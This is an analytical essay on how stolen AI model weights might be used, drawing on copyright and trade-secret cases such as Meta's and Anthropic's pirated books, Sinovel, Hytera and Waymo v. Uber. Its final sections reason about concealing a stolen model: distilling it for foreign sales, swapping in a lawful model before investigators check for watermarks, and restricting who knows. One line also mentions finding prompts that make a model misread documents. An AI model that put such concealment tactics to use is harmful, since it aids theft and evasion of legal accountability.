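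The authors suing Meta have one remaining claim, that it distributed their books to other BitTorrent users. In 2026 Meta replied that any such sharing was part of obtaining the books for training and was therefore fair use too. The authors objected that Meta had known about the claim since November 2024 without raising this defence (TorrentFreak, *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*). In August a judge refused to excuse Zuckerberg from testifying in four copyright cases (Moreno, 2026, *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*).

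Anthropic still faces suits from authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement. In a separate case, music publishers are seeking $3 billion from it, alleging that it pirated more than 20,000 songs and other works.

### How the downloads came to light

Authors first learned of the pirated books from the companies' own publications. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA listed Books3 among its training data, and authors sued within five months. Authors first sued Anthropic over its acknowledged use of the Pile, a public text collection that included Books3. The downloads from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, which led to the settlement, became known only when Anthropic had to answer the authors' questions.

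Even then, the facts came out slowly. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing which data it had used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. The authors suing Meta could not add claims about torrenting until January 2025, a year and a half after they had sued. Chhabria allowed the change partly because an earlier reference in the case indicated that Meta was not torrenting (PayAuthors, 2026, *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta*).

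If a company never publicly mentioned using stolen weights, the developer's lawyers would have no such starting point, but they might still catch it downloading the file. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, monitors BitTorrent for people sharing its work. It says it traced downloads of nearly 2,400 of its films between 2018 and 2025 to 47 internet addresses on Meta's corporate network (Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*).

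Strike 3 claims Meta wanted its films to train video models. Meta says the small number of downloads over seven years looks more like personal use. In June 2026 a judge let the $359 million suit proceed. A careful company would not download leaked weights from its own network.

### Would companies treat stolen weights the same way?

The book cases show that legal exposure does not reliably stop companies from using illegal copies in private. Senior people at both Anthropic and Meta were involved, and employees recognised the legal problem at the time. Hundreds of Anthropic's engineers could open the pirated library, yet none appears to have reported it publicly before the lawsuit. The lawsuits did not deter customers either. Microsoft and Amazon began offering Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month that authors sued Meta over pirated books in the training data of Llama 2's predecessor.

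But the companies had a plausible defence in fair use, and for training it largely succeeded. Trade-secret law has no equivalent. Even if copyright protects model weights, a company that ran a competitor's stolen model would be using it for its original purpose without paying for access, so its fair-use defence would probably fail on both the purpose of the use and the effect on the market.

Books were also only a small part of the training data. They made up 4.5% of the mixture for the first LLaMA, including out-of-copyright works. Anthropic could destroy its pirated files and keep selling Claude, but a company that ran stolen weights would have no product left if a court made it delete them.

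The plaintiffs would also be different. No single author had lost enough to justify the cost of years of litigation against Anthropic, so the case depended on lawyers willing to represent hundreds of thousands of rights holders together. A frontier developer whose model was stolen could pay for its own lawsuit, claim the full loss, and ask prosecutors to investigate.

Employees might also be more willing to report the use of stolen weights than of pirated books. Many engineers probably saw training on pirated books as a common practice whose legality was unsettled, but few could believe that running a competitor's stolen model was legal. Engineers often move between AI companies, so some would have friends or former colleagues at the company whose model was stolen. The company using the model could reduce the risk of a report by telling only a few people, but a small group would have trouble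 building a major product on the model without others asking where it came from.

A company that wanted to repeat what Anthropic and Meta did with books would therefore be more likely to study a stolen model, or use its answers to train another model, than to sell access to the stolen one. The stolen model would then be one of many inputs, as the books were.

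## Stolen industrial technology sold under another country's protection

American courts could make Anthropic and Meta hand over their internal messages because both companies are in the United States. A company in another country may be able to ignore such an order, particularly if its own government doesn't want to enforce it. The cases of Sinovel and Hytera, two Chinese manufacturers that used American companies' code, show how much the code's owner can still achieve against a foreign company.

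### Sinovel and the turbine software

American Superconductor, now called AMSC, makes the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its software keeps a turbine connected when the grid's voltage briefly drops, which China's grid rules began to require around 2010. Sinovel, a partly state-owned company in Beijing, built the turbines and provided three-quarters of AMSC's revenue, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018).

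By March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy over $700 million more in products and services. Instead of paying, it stole AMSC's software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who led automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel. On 7 March he secretly downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin.

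Josh Mayers, the FBI agent in charge of the case, told the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection (2021) that Sinovel gave Karabasevic an apartment in Beijing and a test bench that reproduced a turbine's electronics. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes the indictment, where a Sinovel manager reports on 2 June that the modified software had passed a test on 21 turbines in Gansu province. AMSC discovered the copying when its engineers ran test software that should have shut a turbine down and the blades kept turning.

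The theft nearly destroyed AMSC. It lost almost 700 jobs (over half its workforce) and more than $1 billion in share value. An American court later put its losses from the theft at over $550 million.

### AMSC in the Chinese courts

In September 2011 AMSC sued Sinovel in China for copyright infringement and trade-secret theft. Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Austria the same month, which gave AMSC unusually strong evidence, but the company still waited three years for a first substantive hearing.

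In 2015, Chinese courts dismissed two copyright claims, worth about $6 million and $200,000, citing a lack of evidence. The main claim, for about $446 million over trade secrets, was still undecided when AMSC updated its investors in February 2018. Sinovel had filed its own claim for about $184 million with Beijing's arbitration commission, alleging that AMSC's goods were faulty.

In February 2014 China's Supreme People's Court ruled that AMSC's copyright cases against Sinovel could go ahead, according to Modern Power Systems. But CBS News' *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016) reports that Chinese authorities refused to investigate the theft. It also reports that hackers broke into AMSC's network, apparently to learn its legal strategy. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for AMSC, blamed a Chinese military unit. China denies conducting economic espionage.

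### The turbines in Massachusetts

Sinovel gave American prosecutors much better evidence by exporting the stolen software. It installed four turbines in three Massachusetts towns, less than 40 miles from AMSC's headquarters. FBI agents learned to climb the turbines so they could copy their software. Mayers says the agents had to avoid alerting Sinovel, because it could replace the stolen software with the licensed version over the internet.

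A Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and that July the judge fined it $1.5 million. The Justice Department described this as the maximum, although it had said in its 2013 announcement, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, that the fine could be up to twice the loss on each count. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of AMSC's losses, and made the first payment seven years after the test in Gansu.

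The settlement left the software in Chinese turbines. According to AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), the company licensed Sinovel to use the technology in Sinovel's main type of turbine and promised not to sue Sinovel's suppliers or customers over it. Mayers says Sinovel had planned to update thousands of turbines in China, but no court seems to have established how many received the stolen code.

Sinovel closed eight of its ten foreign subsidiaries in 2013, including the American one, according to China Daily's *Sinovel Wind shuts four overseas subsidiaries* (2013). Prosecutors said it had fled the United States to avoid prosecution, but a spokeswoman quoted in Windtech International's *Sinovel closes foreign subsidiaries* said the closures had nothing to do with the charges. The first four closures came two months before the indictment, and China's wind industry was in a slump, so Sinovel probably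 had other reasons to cut back. One of the Massachusetts turbines was still running in January 2016.

### Hytera's radios

Hytera, a radio manufacturer in Shenzhen, struggled to develop digital two-way radios to compete with Motorola's. It hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files, including source code, before leaving Motorola. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), Hytera used this material to make radios that customers could not functionally distinguish from Motorola's. It was selling them by about 2010.

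Motorola sued in Illinois in 2017, and in February 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million. The judge cut this to about $544 million in January 2021. That included about $136 million each for copyright infringement and trade-secret theft, plus $272 million as punishment for the theft.

ASIS International's *US Charges Chinese Firm with Walkie Talkie Technology Theft* reports that the judge also refused to ban sales of the radios and ordered Hytera to pay royalties instead. The court set the rates in 2022. Hytera missed the first payment and put about $56 million into escrow only in September 2023, after a judge held it in contempt.

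In July 2024 an appeals court largely upheld the award and told the trial court to reconsider a permanent ban. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) explains that Motorola's trade-secret claim could cover Hytera's profits on its radios anywhere in the world, including China, because Hytera had promoted them at American trade shows, which was enough of a link to the United States. But the copyright award had to exclude foreign sales, according to the National Law Review's *Message Received*.

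### A worldwide ban that lasted two weeks

An American judge briefly banned Hytera from selling two-way radios worldwide for disobeying a court order, not for the original theft. In 2022 Hytera had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its redesigned radios did not use Motorola's secrets or code. In March 2024 the American judge ordered it to stop pursuing that case. When Hytera failed to comply, she imposed the ban on 2 April, along with a fine of $1 million a day.

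Hytera then moved to withdraw the Shenzhen case, and on 16 April the appeals court suspended the ban and the fine. An American court could therefore influence what Hytera did in a Chinese court, because it still had business abroad to lose. The ban was too short to show whether Hytera would have given up its sales in China.

Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets in January 2025. In March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million but ordered no additional payment to Motorola, because Hytera's civil payments offset what it owed. *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* (Bott, 2026) puts the civil total at roughly $600 million. Six of the seven employees charged were still at large, according to The Bureau's *U.S. Judge Fines Chinese Telecom Firm Hytera $50 Million for Trade-Secret Theft*.

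Hytera is still selling radios and told investors that month that it was expanding in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, as Shao reports in *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*. The lawsuit is not the only obstacle to its sales in the United States, where it also faces security restrictions on new equipment. Motorola is still arguing over the redesigned radios, and in August 2026 it was trying to add Hytera's newest model to the suit (Wood, 2026, *Motorola Rival Blasts 'Rush' To Add Latest Radio To IP Fight*).

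Hytera's civil liability is about ten times what Sinovel paid AMSC. This may be partly because Sinovel had already closed most of its foreign offices, while Hytera wanted to keep selling abroad and had to deal with courts there.

Huawei responded quickly to one civil suit when it was trying to enter the American market. Cisco sued it in January 2003 for copying router software, and by July 2004 Huawei had agreed to change the disputed products. Criminal liability came much later, in November 2026, when a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets from American companies. The evidence included the copying of Cisco's code. Legal 500's *The Huawei Verdict* (2026) reports that sentencing is due in September 2027 and that Huawei expects to appeal.

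### Waymo and Uber in the same court

When one court has jurisdiction over both companies, the owner can get an order much sooner. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016 to found a company called Otto. Uber bought Otto that summer. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber in San Francisco in February 2017.

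Eleven weeks later, Judge Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. Uber fired Levandowski in May. In February 2018, four days into the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreeing not to use Waymo's confidential information.

| | Sinovel and AMSC | Hytera and Motorola | Uber and Waymo |
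|---|---|---|---|
| First known or alleged use | June 2011 | About 2010 | 2016 |
| Owner's first lawsuit | September 2011 | March 2017 | February 2017 |
| First remedy with a real effect | $32.5 million paid, July 2018 | $56 million in escrow, September 2023 | Order to return the files, May 2017 |
| Time since first use | 7 years | About 13 years | Under 18 months |
| Time since lawsuit | Nearly 7 years | 6½ years | 11 weeks |

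The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of jurisdiction. Uber was still developing its cars, so it had no product to withdraw from customers, and it denied using Waymo's secrets. An order to return files is also easier to obtain than hundreds of millions of dollars. Uber may not have removed everything, either. In 2019 it told investors that an independent expert had objected to some functions in its software, and that it might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence.

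### If a company abroad used a stolen model

No company is publicly known to have sold a stolen frontier model from a country that protected it, so what follows is inference from the cases above.

Such a company could probably use the model in its own country for as long as it was useful. The developer could sue there, but it would need evidence from servers in that country, and AMSC failed to persuade Chinese courts even after a thief had confessed. Unlike a turbine, which lasts for decades, a stolen model would probably be obsolete long before a seven-year case ended. The company might still owe damages, but the developer might not be able to collect them.

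If the company sold the model abroad, the developer could also sue foreign customers who knew about the theft, claim the seller's assets in other countries, and ask hosting providers or payment firms to stop dealing with the seller. The US government could impose sanctions without a trial, as it did on Linwei Ding's company. These measures would threaten a business that earned most of its money abroad much more than one with a large domestic market.

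An online service would also leave less evidence abroad than Sinovel's turbines did. FBI agents could copy the turbine software in Massachusetts, but a model's weights would stay on servers in the seller's own country. The seller could also switch to a lawful model as soon as it suspected an investigation, much as Mayers feared Sinovel would do with its turbines. The developer could still look for a watermark or other traces in the service's answers, but only before the switch.

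A careful company might use the stolen model only for domestic customers and its own research, and sell foreign customers a model distilled from it, which would be much harder to trace to the theft.

A company that depended on a stolen model could not be sure that its own government would keep protecting it. Officials might decide that the company's advantage was not worth a trade dispute, or local competitors might complain that it was benefiting from a crime.

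### Why a state agency might keep the weights secret

An intelligence agency that stole a model would have less reason to fear a lawsuit, but it would have other reasons to limit who could use the model, most obviously to protect its source. If the developer learned of the theft, it could close the security hole or find the insider, and the agency would lose access to the next model. That access could be worth more than the current model's commercial value.

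The agency might also want to keep the model from rivals. If it published the weights, other governments and criminals could use them, including against the agency's own country. A foreign developer that knew which model the agency was running could search its own copy for weaknesses, such as prompts that make it misread a document. Secrecy would also help avoid sanctions or retaliation.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, read reports from Soviet spies inside the American project and used them to direct his colleagues, most of whom did not know where the information came from. An intelligence agency could likewise give a few trusted researchers a stolen AI model's answers or training methods without revealing their source.

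To preserve secrecy, the agency would have to keep the model from most of its country's companies. Governments sometimes pass stolen secrets to industry. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies to help Chinese competitors. An agency under pressure to help domestic AI companies might therefore share a stolen model with one or two of them. Each additional user would make a leak more likely, and a company that suddenly improved its products would have to explain how.
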